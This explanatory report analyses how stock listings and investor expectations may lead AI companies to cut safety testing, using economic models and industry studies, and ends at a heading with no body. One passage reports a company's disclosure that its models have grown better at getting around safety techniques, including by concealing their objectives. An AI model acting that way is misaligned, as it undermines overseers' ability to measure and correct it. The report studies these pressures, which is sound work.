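# How stock market listings and investor expectations affect safety practice at AI companies

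## AI companies, their investors and the safety work at stake

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Most companies that build frontier models, the AI models among the most capable of their time, funded their early growth with money from private investors and larger technology companies. In 2026 two of them, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, turned to the stock market in the two largest IPOs on record. These companies also test their models for dangers, build safeguards, publish reports on the results and sometimes hold a model back. This safety work takes time and money, and people who buy shares in a fast-growing company expect the company to keep growing.

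Suppose a company plans to release a new model in the first week of December and is counting on its sales to reach the revenue investors expect for the quarter. In late November, the safety team reports odd test results and asks for two more months. If the managers agree, the release slips to February and the company misses the revenue figure. If they refuse, customers get a model whose odd test results haven't been explained. The managers could also compromise, for example by releasing the model to a few customers while testing continues. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described nearly this case in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026): a dispute over whether a very advanced model is safe enough, or whether the company should wait "a couple of months to do extra tests".

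### What a listing changes

Before an IPO, a company's shares belong to its founders, its staff and a limited number of funds and business partners. Afterwards anyone can own them. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Other people became owners without deciding to, through index funds, which hold whatever shares are in a published list. Funds that follow the lists of the index company MSCI had ten trading days to buy SpaceX, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Most large institutions would in effect hold all the big AI companies at once, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Shareholders therefore do not all want the same thing from a release decision, since an owner of all the companies gains little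 when one takes customers from another and could lose a lot from an accident that damages the whole industry.

Shareholders do not necessarily get a say in a delay, either. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its IPO. The first day's closing price valued the whole company at about $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares in all, so the buyers got roughly a twentieth of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) contains its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before an IPO. Under the terms it sets out, the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. The new shareholders cannot vote down a delay, but they can sell their shares.

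They can do that on any trading day, which is probably the clearest difference from private ownership. A private company's shares get a new price only when it raises money or arranges a sale of staff shares, perhaps a few times a year. Anthropic's shares, sold at $83 each in its IPO, opened at $111.50 and closed that afternoon at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company's value fell from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon to about $1.75 trillion at the close. Managers who announce a delayed model can now see investors' reaction in the share price within minutes, and so can every employee who owns shares.

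Listed companies in the United States have also had to report their finances every quarter since 1970 (Journal of Accountancy, *SEC proposes semiannual reporting option for public companies*). In May, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) proposed letting them report every six months instead. The proposal was still pending in late November, when a group of professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. If a release is equally likely to fall on any date in the year, a two-month delay has a two-in-three chance of pushing it past the end of a quarter and a one-in-three chance of pushing it past the end of a half-year. Fewer delays would therefore show up in the accounts under six-month reporting, though a long enough delay would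 show up under either rule.

Analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of what each report will contain, and investors trade on the difference between forecast and result. Even very fast growth can therefore disappoint investors. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127% on a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, used the same figures to report that growth had slowed and that the company had gone back to an operating loss. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, working from a slightly lower early number, put growth over the previous three months at 45% and called it "not good". Such growth can disappoint partly because of the high price investors are asked to pay. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic's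 third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on*, reported analysts' view that a lot would have to go right for investors to beat the market, even if the shares sold at a valuation below the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion Anthropic was then seeking.

A lock-up is an agreement that stops insiders from selling their shares for a set time after an IPO, often about six months, so that heavy selling does not push the price down. Anthropic's is looser. Staff and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 10% of their combined holdings from the first day of trading, and more shares may become available for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Counted from the day before trading begins, those later dates run from mid-December 2026 to early February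 2027. An employee who hopes to sell in January has a personal reason to dislike a delay announced in December, but just as much reason to fear a public accident that month, so it is unclear whether the lock-up dates encourage or discourage caution.

### What private investors could already demand

Companies face pressure from investors before an IPO, though the IPO changes that pressure. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, commonly negotiate for board seats, regular financial reports and a veto over certain large decisions, such as selling the company or issuing a new class of shares. They can also pay in instalments and attach conditions to the later ones, terms that a large group of small shareholders could not negotiate. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, and disclosed that the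 sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

A private investor's main source of influence is usually the next round of funding. A company that spends more than it earns has to raise more money, and an investor who thinks it has been too slow with its products can offer a lower price for its shares or decline to invest. The sooner the company will run out of money, the more this matters. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion of it, although its commitments to buy computing power were several times larger. A company in that position can turn down an impatient investor more easily than one with six months of cash left.

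Investors don't need votes to have this kind of influence either. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to its Form S-1. But a partner that also supplies a developer's chips or sells its models to customers has a lot of bargaining power.

In some ways, private owners can put more pressure on a company than public shareholders can. There are few of them, they know the company well, and its managers can't easily ignore them. They can also be more patient, because a fund that has tied up its money for years gains nothing from a good quarter alone. A director from such a fund can hear in confidence why the safety team wants two more months and judge whether the reason is good. A listed company could publish the reason, but it might not want to reveal a weakness in its model to attackers and rivals.

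### The safety work that a company can shorten

Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies do much of this work in the weeks before a release, when staff and outside specialists check whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives the people who use or supervise it. A company in a hurry can run fewer of these tests, give outsiders days when they asked for weeks, or test an unfinished version and assume the results hold for the final one.

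Keeping the same testing schedule may also amount to a cut in safety work if newer models are harder to test. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights passages in which Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said that its ability to measure alignment, or how far the models act as their developers intend, "may decline as a result". If it does, four weeks of testing will reveal less about a new model than it did about an older one. Anthropic also disclosed that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a fault that testers miss in one model could affect the checks on the next.

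Staff and computing power for safety work are easier to cut quietly. The chips that run safety experiments can also train the next model or serve paying customers, and a company can keep its safety team at full size while giving it fewer chips.

Safeguards are protections that stay in place after release, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and limits on who may use certain abilities. Unlike a test, a safeguard keeps costing money. Filters use computing power on every request and sometimes block harmless ones, which annoys customers. A company can loosen them gradually without making a decision that looks like cutting safety. Safeguards may also fall short even at full strength. NPR reported that Anthropic told investors it could give no assurance that its safeguards would prove adequate, or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict.

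Developers usually publish a system card, sometimes called a model card, that describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card can come out weeks after the model or include little about the tests that went badly. Outsiders then lose their best means of noticing other cuts to safety work, though this does not make the model itself more dangerous.

Last, there is the freedom to withhold a model, temporarily or permanently. This is more an option than a task, and a company can lose it long before the safety team has anything to report. Delaying a release becomes much more expensive once managers have promised customers a date or counted on the release for revenue they have led investors to expect.

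### Which AI companies are listed

The AI companies whose shares already trade went public in very different circumstances. Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta listed years before frontier models existed and earn most of their money from other products. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, listed in Hong Kong within days of each other in January 2026. SpaceX had only recently merged with xAI when it went public (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*), so its shareholders own both a rocket business and an AI developer. Its shares rose 19% on their first day (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*).

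Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its Form S-1 to the SEC, and OpenAI filed its own preliminary papers later that month. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had since ruled out a listing in 2026, partly on safety grounds.

| Company | Listed since | Notes |
|---|---|---|
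| Microsoft | March 1986 | Large software and cloud business |
| Alphabet | August 2004, as Google | Develops the Gemini models |
| Meta | May 2012, as Facebook | Most revenue comes from advertising |
| Zhipu | January 2026 | Hong Kong |
| MiniMax | January 2026 | Hong Kong |
| SpaceX, with xAI | 12 June 2026 | Raised about $75 billion |
| Anthropic | 19 November 2026 | Raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private placement (a sale to selected investors outside the public offering) |
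| OpenAI | Not listed | Filed a draft in June 2026; listing put off |

### The comparison that matters

Nobody can directly observe whether a listed company does less safety work than it would have done in private hands, because only one of the two cases happens. Anthropic, for example, is now listed, so there is no private Anthropic to compare it with.

Comparing listed developers with private ones, such as Alphabet with OpenAI, is an unreliable way to measure the effect of listing. Alphabet's huge advertising business makes a late model matter less to it, whoever owns its shares. Companies also choose when to list. Altman told Ma that OpenAI needs to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". If the more cautious companies stay private for reasons like that, the listed ones will look careless even if listing has not changed their behavior.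 Anthropic does not fit this pattern neatly, since it built its reputation on safety and listed before OpenAI did.

Comparing one company before and after its IPO removes some of these differences but adds others. By early December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for little more than two weeks, and its first results as a listed company, for the December quarter, should come early in 2027. The pressure may also have started well before trading began. The company was preparing to attract public investors from June, and by 2 November it had published a quarter's results for them to judge. A baseline without this pressure would have to come from an earlier period, when the company's models were weaker and needed different tests.

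Spending and headcount alone are poor measures of whether a company is doing less on safety after it lists. A company could use IPO money to double its safety staff and still fall behind if the danger from its models grew faster than the team. It is more useful to ask whether, given the same warning from the same safety team, the listed company's managers would wait as long in December as they would have before the listing.

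Tallarita told NPR that when a decision taken for safety hurts the business, the share price will react and investors will have reason to push back. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He said the listing had left Anthropic financially stronger and more determined to do the right thing. A forecast and a promise are not much evidence, but Amodei's point about money deserves to be taken seriously, because a company with enough money to withstand a poor quarter may be more willing to wait than a private one that must raise its next round soon.

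## How a share price can lead managers to cut safety work that investors cannot see

A company with plenty of cash might still hurry a release to protect its share price, though the reason isn't obvious. If rushing a release harms the company in the long run, investors should value the shares less, so managers who want a high share price should take two extra months to test the model. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers neglect the future when they own little stock and their pay rewards accounting profit, or when they misunderstand what moves share prices. If he was right, paying managers in stock should protect safety work.

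Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) reached the opposite conclusion without assuming that investors are foolish or impatient. In his model, managers can raise current profit by giving up a larger amount later, and investors see the profit but not what managers gave up for it. Investors reasonably use current profit to forecast future profit, because companies that earn more this year tend to earn more next year. Managers who care about today's share price therefore want to inflate this year's profit, and they do so even though investors expect it and allow for it.

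### A testing cut that adds $100 million to profit

In a hypothetical example, managers at an AI company can add $100 million to this year's profit by shortening the tests on a new model, which saves money and brings the release forward. The faults this leaves undetected will later cost the company an expected $150 million in present value, so the cut destroys $50 million of value. Investors see only the higher profit. They take part of it as a lasting improvement in the business and add $300 million to the value of the shares.

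Say a manager puts weight *a* on today's share price and weight 1 − *a* on the company's long-run value. The cut brings a gain of 300*a* and a loss of 50(1 − *a*), so the manager makes it if

300*a* > 50(1 − *a*)

This works out to *a* > 1/7, or about 14%. A manager who plans to sell a fifth of their shares next month therefore has a reason to cut the tests, unlike one who will keep every share for decades.

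That is the manager's temptation when investors take the reported profit at face value. But investors can do the same calculation, and if they know that a manager's weight is above one-seventh, they will assume the manager has cut testing. They will then subtract $100 million from the reported profit before making their forecasts, and allow for $150 million in future losses. The table shows the resulting change in share value, in millions of dollars, compared with a company that tests fully and whose investors trust it to do so.

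| | Manager keeps the tests | Manager cuts the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect full testing | 0 | +300 |
| Investors expect a cut | −350 | −50 |

Because of the −350, the manager can't just test fully and wait for investors to notice. With full testing, profit is $100 million below what investors expected from a company that cuts testing. They blame the shortfall on a weak business and lower their valuation of future profits by $200 million. They also still deduct $150 million for faults that the tests have caught.

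Whatever investors expect, then, cutting tests makes the shares worth $300 million more, so the manager cuts them. Investors expect this and do not overpay, so the shares end up worth $50 million less than they would be with full testing. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The manager would gain from a binding promise to keep the tests, but investors cannot check whether the company has kept that promise.

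### The equations behind the example

Stein starts from a company's "natural" earnings in period *t*, meaning what it would earn if managers did nothing to inflate them:

eₜⁿ = zₜ + vₜ

Here zₜ is the lasting part of earnings, which equals last period's value plus a random change, zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + uₜ. The other part, vₜ, is good or bad luck that disappears by the next period. Both uₜ and vₜ average zero, and their variances, σᵤ² and σᵥ², measure how widely they spread around zero. Neither investors nor managers can observe zₜ and vₜ separately.

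Reported earnings, eₜ, also depend on how much managers borrow from the future:

eₜ = eₜⁿ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

Here bₜ is the amount managers add to this period's earnings by borrowing from the next period's, for instance by skipping tests. The term c(bₜ₋₁) is how much last period's borrowing reduces earnings now. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + *r* dollars a period later, where *r* is the return that shareholders require, so the rate is fair. Each further dollar costs more, because managers give up the least valuable work first. The company is therefore worth most when managers borrow nothing.

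The company pays out its earnings each period, and the share price afterwards is the present value of all the earnings that investors expect:

Pₜ = Eₜ[eₜ₊₁]/(1 + r) + Eₜ[eₜ₊₂]/(1 + r)² + …

Eₜ stands for investors' expectation, given every earnings figure so far. The manager chooses bₜ to make the following sum as large as possible:

Uₜ = eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r)

Uₜ is the manager's payoff, and π is the fraction of shares the manager will sell at today's price, which corresponds to *a* in the example. Earnings after period *t* + 1 drop out because today's borrowing doesn't affect them.

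Investors who expect managers to borrow a steady amount *b* every period work backwards from the reported figure to the natural one, eₜⁿ = eₜ + c(b) − b. They then forecast future natural earnings from a weighted average of past ones. The latest figure gets the weight

α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2, where k = σᵤ²/σᵥ²

If most changes in earnings are temporary luck, *k* and α₀ are near zero and one good year barely changes investors' forecasts, but α₀ is close to 1 if most changes last. An extra dollar of earnings raises the forecast for every later period by α₀ dollars, and those increases are together worth α₀/*r* today.

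Borrowing one more dollar gives the manager that dollar and πα₀/*r* through the share price. It costs (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + *r*), where c′(b) is the amount the company loses next period because of the last dollar borrowed. Managers keep borrowing until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + *r* and managers borrow nothing. The invented example sets *r* at 10% and α₀ at 0.2. A surprise dollar of profit then raises the value of the shares by $3, which is the dollar itself plus 0.2/0.1, or $2, of expected future profit. A surprise $100 million therefore raises it by $300 million. At π = 1/7 the formula gives 1.65, so managers would give up as much as $1.65 next year for a dollar now. That $1.65 is worth $1.50 today, the same ratio as the example's $150 million to $100 million. At π = 0.3 they would give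 up as much as $2.51 next year.

Jensen's remedy of more stock therefore helps only if managers hold the stock until the damage from cutting safety work would appear. In Stein's model that takes one period, but a fault in an AI model might take two years to cause trouble. A manager who sells a little stock each month, and has sold half of it by then, gives the share price a weight of about one-half in the original safety decision, even if each sale is small.

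Safety failures are also rare, unlike the steady costs that Stein had in mind. An expected loss of $150 million could be a 1% chance of losing $15 billion. In 99 cases out of 100, the company's later accounts would show no trace of the cut, so investors would have little evidence for correcting their guesses. Managers can also misjudge the odds, and keeping the company private would not correct that mistake. A manager who puts the chance at 0.6% will expect a loss of only $90 million and will cut the tests even without ever selling a share.

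### Rewarding revenue when nobody can measure safety

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. They gave the example of teachers paid by their students' test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests don't measure them. A similar problem arises inside an AI company, where revenue is easier to measure than safety. A quarter without an accident could mean that the testers did well or that the company was lucky.

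Take an employee who divides effort between revenue and safety, where the employer can measure only revenue, and only roughly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the best bonus per unit of measured revenue, *s*, is

s = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on revenue, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on safety. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of work becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome safety work becomes when the employee spends more effort on revenue. ρ measures the employee's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring revenue.

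When the two tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the more valuable safety work is, the smaller the revenue bonus should be. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best bonus falls to zero once effort on safety is worth twice as much as effort on revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered employees who can move their attention freely between a measured task and an unmeasured one, in a job that is worthless if the unmeasured task isn't done. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even for an employee who doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would pull all the employee's attention to the measured task.

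A fixed wage works in their model because people do some work willingly, without a bonus. Anthropic may have had more of that willingness than most companies. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Former employees told her that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people, though a spokesperson said it remained true to its vision. She spoke to only three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who may not be typical. But if newer staff care less about safety, the same salary will get less safety work from them.

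Employers can also split the tasks between different people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer does best by giving the easily measured work to one employee with strong incentives and the hard-to-measure work to another with weak ones. An AI company could pay its sales staff by revenue and its safety testers a flat salary. Stock pay partly undoes this separation, because a tester's shares rise after a strong quarter just as a salesperson's do.

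### How much stock Anthropic's staff hold

NPR put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. The estimate values about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are shares promised to staff over time, at the $83 offer price. That averages $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), but holdings differ widely between early and recent staff. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cited outside estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million.

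Options can encourage gambling, because the holder gains if the share price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls. Anthropic's options mostly don't have this effect. Cameron reported that staff can buy the shares at an average of $2.91, so unless the share price collapses, an option gains or loses nearly a dollar for every dollar the share does. If the price fell by $10, an employee with average holdings would lose about $5.3 million. That gives employees a reason to fear an accident, but only if it would happen while they still own the shares.

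The right to sell on the first day gave staff a direct interest in that day's price. Non-founders could sell 10% of their shares, up to 315 million in total according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $31 billion at the day's close. Nobody outside the company knows how many were sold. An employee who sold 10% and planned to keep the rest would put a weight of 0.1 on the first-day price, below the one-seventh in the example. That weight rises if the employee sells more before any hidden damage appears.

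The next four lock-up dates will let insiders and business partners sell about 1.3 billion more shares. MarketWatch noted that a further 1.7 billion become available for sale on the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. The release of those 1.7 billion shares fits Stein's model closely, because holders can sell just after investors revise the price using a new profit figure. Anyone who plans to sell then would benefit from a strong December quarter, which still has several weeks to run.

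For most employees, though, the effect on daily work is probably small, because one engineer among 5,300 can hardly move the share price and would receive only a tiny part of the gain. The incentive matters most for the few people who decide when to release a model. It may also affect how colleagues treat a tester who asks for a delay. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told NPR that so much new wealth would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

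Those few people include the seven founders. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that each held about 240 million shares, a stake that NPR valued at more than $20 billion after the IPO. *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that they had filed to sell $1.96 billion of stock in total, about $280 million each. They seem to have sold the stock in the IPO, before the price fell. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million shares in the offering, which at $83 each come to the same $1.96 billion.

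The sale amounts to about 1.4% of each founder's holding, so the weight they place on the offer price is far below the example's threshold of one-seventh. Tangermann reported that they may sell up to 29% after the company's first-quarter earnings. A founder who planned to sell the full 29% would place a weight of about 0.29 on the share price at that point, twice the threshold.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which leaves them less to gain personally from a high share price. But the pledge is voluntary and revocable, as Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and the size of the gifts will rise and fall with the share price. A founder who expects to sell shares soon to fund a charity may care about next month's price as much as one who plans to keep the money.

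A company could remove much of the problem by making managers hold their stock for many years. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, explained why it might choose not to. Stock gives managers a reason to look after the business, but shares they can't sell are worth less to them when they need cash. A company may therefore let them sell early and accept some short-termism.

Managers can also care about the share price for reasons unrelated to their own shares. Stein mentioned the threat of a takeover and the need to issue new stock. Neither seems pressing at Anthropic now. The founders and the trust together control the board, which rules out a hostile takeover, and the company's large cash reserve reduces its need to issue stock. But its commitments to buy computing power could force it to sell more shares later, and managers who expect a sale have a reason to keep the price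 up beforehand.

### Don't investors already look ahead?

The main objection to this argument is that a share price already reflects what investors expect a company to earn in the distant future. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* gives the example of a company that modernizes its equipment. The share price rises as soon as other investors recognize the value of the investment, so even short-term shareholders benefit. By the same reasoning, a trader who plans to sell within days should welcome a testing program that prevents an accident years later.

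The reasoning holds when investors can see the investment. The investors in Stein's model also look indefinitely far ahead and make the best possible use of what they know, but they don't know how much future earnings managers have given up to raise current earnings. Managers can therefore still have an incentive to cut investment, even when the market is efficient in this sense.

Investors also back some companies through years of losses, which seems inconsistent with a focus on current profit. Stein accepted that his model applies less strongly to these companies. If a company's value depends on a product it hasn't yet built, this year's earnings are a poor guide to later ones, so α₀ is small. A money manager joked to him that analysts of young technology companies don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive.

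Anthropic is about at that point. Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at a positive $3.9 billion and attributed the reported $80 billion loss to an accounting revaluation of notes. He cited an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, but the company made an operating loss by the stricter measure Nolan used. As its profits become steadier, investors will have more reason to treat each quarter's figure as a guide to the next, and Stein's α₀ should rise.

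Investors who ignore profit may still watch sales growth closely. Aghion and Stein studied a company that can work on either sales growth or profit margins. When investors believe that managers are pursuing growth, sales become the best evidence of the managers' ability, so the share price responds more to sales. This encourages managers to keep pursuing growth. In a simple case of their formulas, an unexpected dollar of profit from higher sales raises the forecast of next period's profit by 75 cents, while a dollar from better margins raises it by 50. They cite the analysts following Amazon, who looked almost entirely at growth until about the end of 1999 and then turned to costs and profits. A company can pursue growth for too long because the first manager to ease off will disappoint investors.

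The headline figures Anthropic gave investors in its IPO included revenue, revenue growth, the number of large customers and gains in computing efficiency. Safety research shared a chapter of the accompanying video with research on new models. If investors mainly reward growth, an AI company gains little by saving on testers' salaries, which are small beside its revenue. It gains much more by releasing a model a few weeks sooner, or by moving chips from safety experiments to serving customers.

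Combining an AI developer with an older business could increase or reduce the pressure on managers to favor short-term earnings. Stein argued that merging a research company with a mature one can make short-termism worse, since investors treat the mature company's earnings as a good guide to the future and managers may cut research spending to raise them. But the older business can also supply cash, so that the researchers don't depend on selling new shares. Alphabet and SpaceX are both such companies, and Stein's model alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

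Jensen also pointed to evidence that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment. Stein replied that this would happen even if managers invested too little. If managers approve only exceptionally good projects, investors will be pleased with the projects they announce. For the same reason, a rise in an AI company's shares after it announced more safety testing would not show that it was testing enough.

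A more serious weakness of Stein's theory is that it is hard to disprove. It predicts cuts in work that outsiders can't observe, and Stein admitted that ordinary accounting data cannot rule out many kinds of short-termism. So researchers have had to look for indirect signs, such as what managers do when they are about to miss an earnings target or when their shares are about to vest.

### When investors can see the safety work

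In the invented example, investors who saw the manager cut the tests would add $100 million for the extra profit and subtract $150 million for the expected damage. The company's market value would immediately fall by $50 million, so a manager who cared at all about the share price would keep the tests. Investors can react this way only if they have reliable information before they set the price and understand what the missing tests were worth. A system card published weeks after the release comes too late, and if it lists the tests without describing how hard the testers tried, investors have to guess how much the tests were worth.

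Publishing measures of safety work can also skew which work gets done. If investors reward the number of tests a company runs, its managers may run many easy tests and neglect the slow, open-ended search for dangers nobody has thought of, much as the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example might drill their students for the exam.

Investors also care mainly about losses that fall on the company. Suppose outsiders would bear $100 million of the expected $150 million loss and never recover it. The company's own expected loss is then only $50 million, and cutting the safety work would raise the value of its shares by $50 million even if investors could see the cut. Disclosure can stop managers from misleading investors, but it gives investors no reason to pay for safety work that protects outsiders.

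Reporting a cost separately may not protect it either. Stein described the chip maker Analog Devices, which set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in young technology companies. At first Analog's profit figures left out these companies' losses, so the companies had no reason to skimp on research to improve Analog's results. In 1985 a change in accounting rules brought the losses into Analog's accounts as a separate expense. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's spending on its own research kept growing. This is only one company, and other things may have contributed to the fall, but the case suggests that managers may cut a cost even when investors can see what it is for. An AI company could try something like the original arrangement by giving an independent safety laboratory several years' money in advance, which would leave less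 to cut in a difficult quarter.

Managers can also tell investors beforehand that they expect to delay some models, so that a delay doesn't suggest weak demand. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus did the reverse, "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". Amodei was clearer on the day of the listing, when he promised to take as long as necessary, but he gave analysts no number of weeks or amount of revenue to put into their forecasts.

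## What studies of other industries found

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so economists studying whether share-price pressure reduces it have looked instead at research budgets, patents, pollution and workplace injuries. Most of their studies compare listed companies with one another, at times when managers have more or less reason to worry about their next results. A few compare listed companies with private ones, which addresses more directly what an IPO changes but is much harder to do well.

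### What finance chiefs would cut to meet a forecast

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed executives at 401 companies, mostly in November 2003. Most respondents were chief financial officers. One question asked what they might do if a quarter was about to end with earnings below target. About 80% of executives at listed companies agreed that they might cut discretionary spending (the question's examples were research, advertising and maintenance). About 55% might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value, but only 8% would alter accounting assumptions. One finance chief explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't readily challenge an ordinary business decision. Auditors would have the same difficulty challenging a decision to shorten a test program.

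The survey also asked executives about a project that would create value, returning 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%. If the project left earnings exactly on the analysts' forecast, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If it meant missing the forecast by ten cents a share, the average fell to 59%. In that second case, the average was 51% among executives at technology companies and 61% among those at other companies, though the difference was only weakly statistically significant.

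Reputation seemed to matter more to these executives than pay. About 77% said that meeting targets helped the management team's reputation, while 40% said it helped employees earn bonuses. One executive told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." A manager with that fear has a reason to cut safety work even without shares to sell, so making managers hold their stock for longer would not remove the pressure to meet targets.

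The sample included 46 private companies, whose answers make the survey weaker evidence against stock markets than it first appears.

| Share of executives who agreed | Listed companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Might cut discretionary spending to meet an earnings target | 80% | 86% |
| Might delay a project at a small loss of value | 55% | 59% |
| Meet targets to maintain or raise the share price | 82% | 39% |
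| Meet targets to avoid breaking the terms of their debt | 27% | 70% |

Executives at private companies were at least as willing to cut, but they worried more about their lenders than about their share price. An AI company that stays private and borrows heavily could therefore face a similar temptation.

The executives were answering questions about a hypothetical quarter, and none of the questions were about safety. Only about one in ten of those approached replied. Graham and colleagues noted that after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, executives may have been more willing to admit cutting a budget than adjusting the accounts.

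### Injuries at companies that just meet their forecasts

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) combined companies' financial results with injury records that individual workplaces filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, between 2002 and 2011. The data contained more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

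In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel could not observe pressure on managers directly, so they looked at companies that met analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share. These companies are more likely than others to have cut spending or pushed their staff harder to reach the forecast. The median workplace in this group recorded 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. Caskey and Ozel put the difference in injury rates at roughly 12%, which would mean four or five extra injuries a year at a site with 1,000 workers.

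Among companies that only just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where output per employee had risen, which would fit a faster pace or longer hours. Injuries were also higher where discretionary spending had fallen unusually far, which may mean the companies had cut training or supervision. This is only a rough sign, because companies don't report safety spending separately.

A busy year could produce the same result even if managers never cut back on safety. Strong demand raises profits, which helps a company reach its forecast, but it also leads to more overtime and more accidents. Caskey and Ozel controlled for several such differences, but they couldn't assign earnings pressure to companies at random. They found that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies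 that depended on government contracts, since governments may turn away bidders with poor safety records. A union might protect workers in any busy year, so the union result fits either explanation. The insurance and contract results are more useful because they suggest that managers under pressure take fewer risks with safety when an injury will soon cost the company money.

Other researchers have since used the same method to study harm to people outside the company. According to UCLA Anderson Review, *Meet, beat, and pollute*, a 2022 paper by Thomas, Yao, Zhang and Zhu, found that American companies released 15% more toxic material in quarters when their earnings were close to the forecast than in quarters when earnings were far from it.

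But analysts may also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that injury rates are lower at companies with more analyst coverage, particularly where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts can pressure managers to meet a forecast and still give them a reason to prevent accidents by asking about them. Analysts who cover AI companies could do the same if they knew which safety questions to ask.

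### When the chief executive's shares vest

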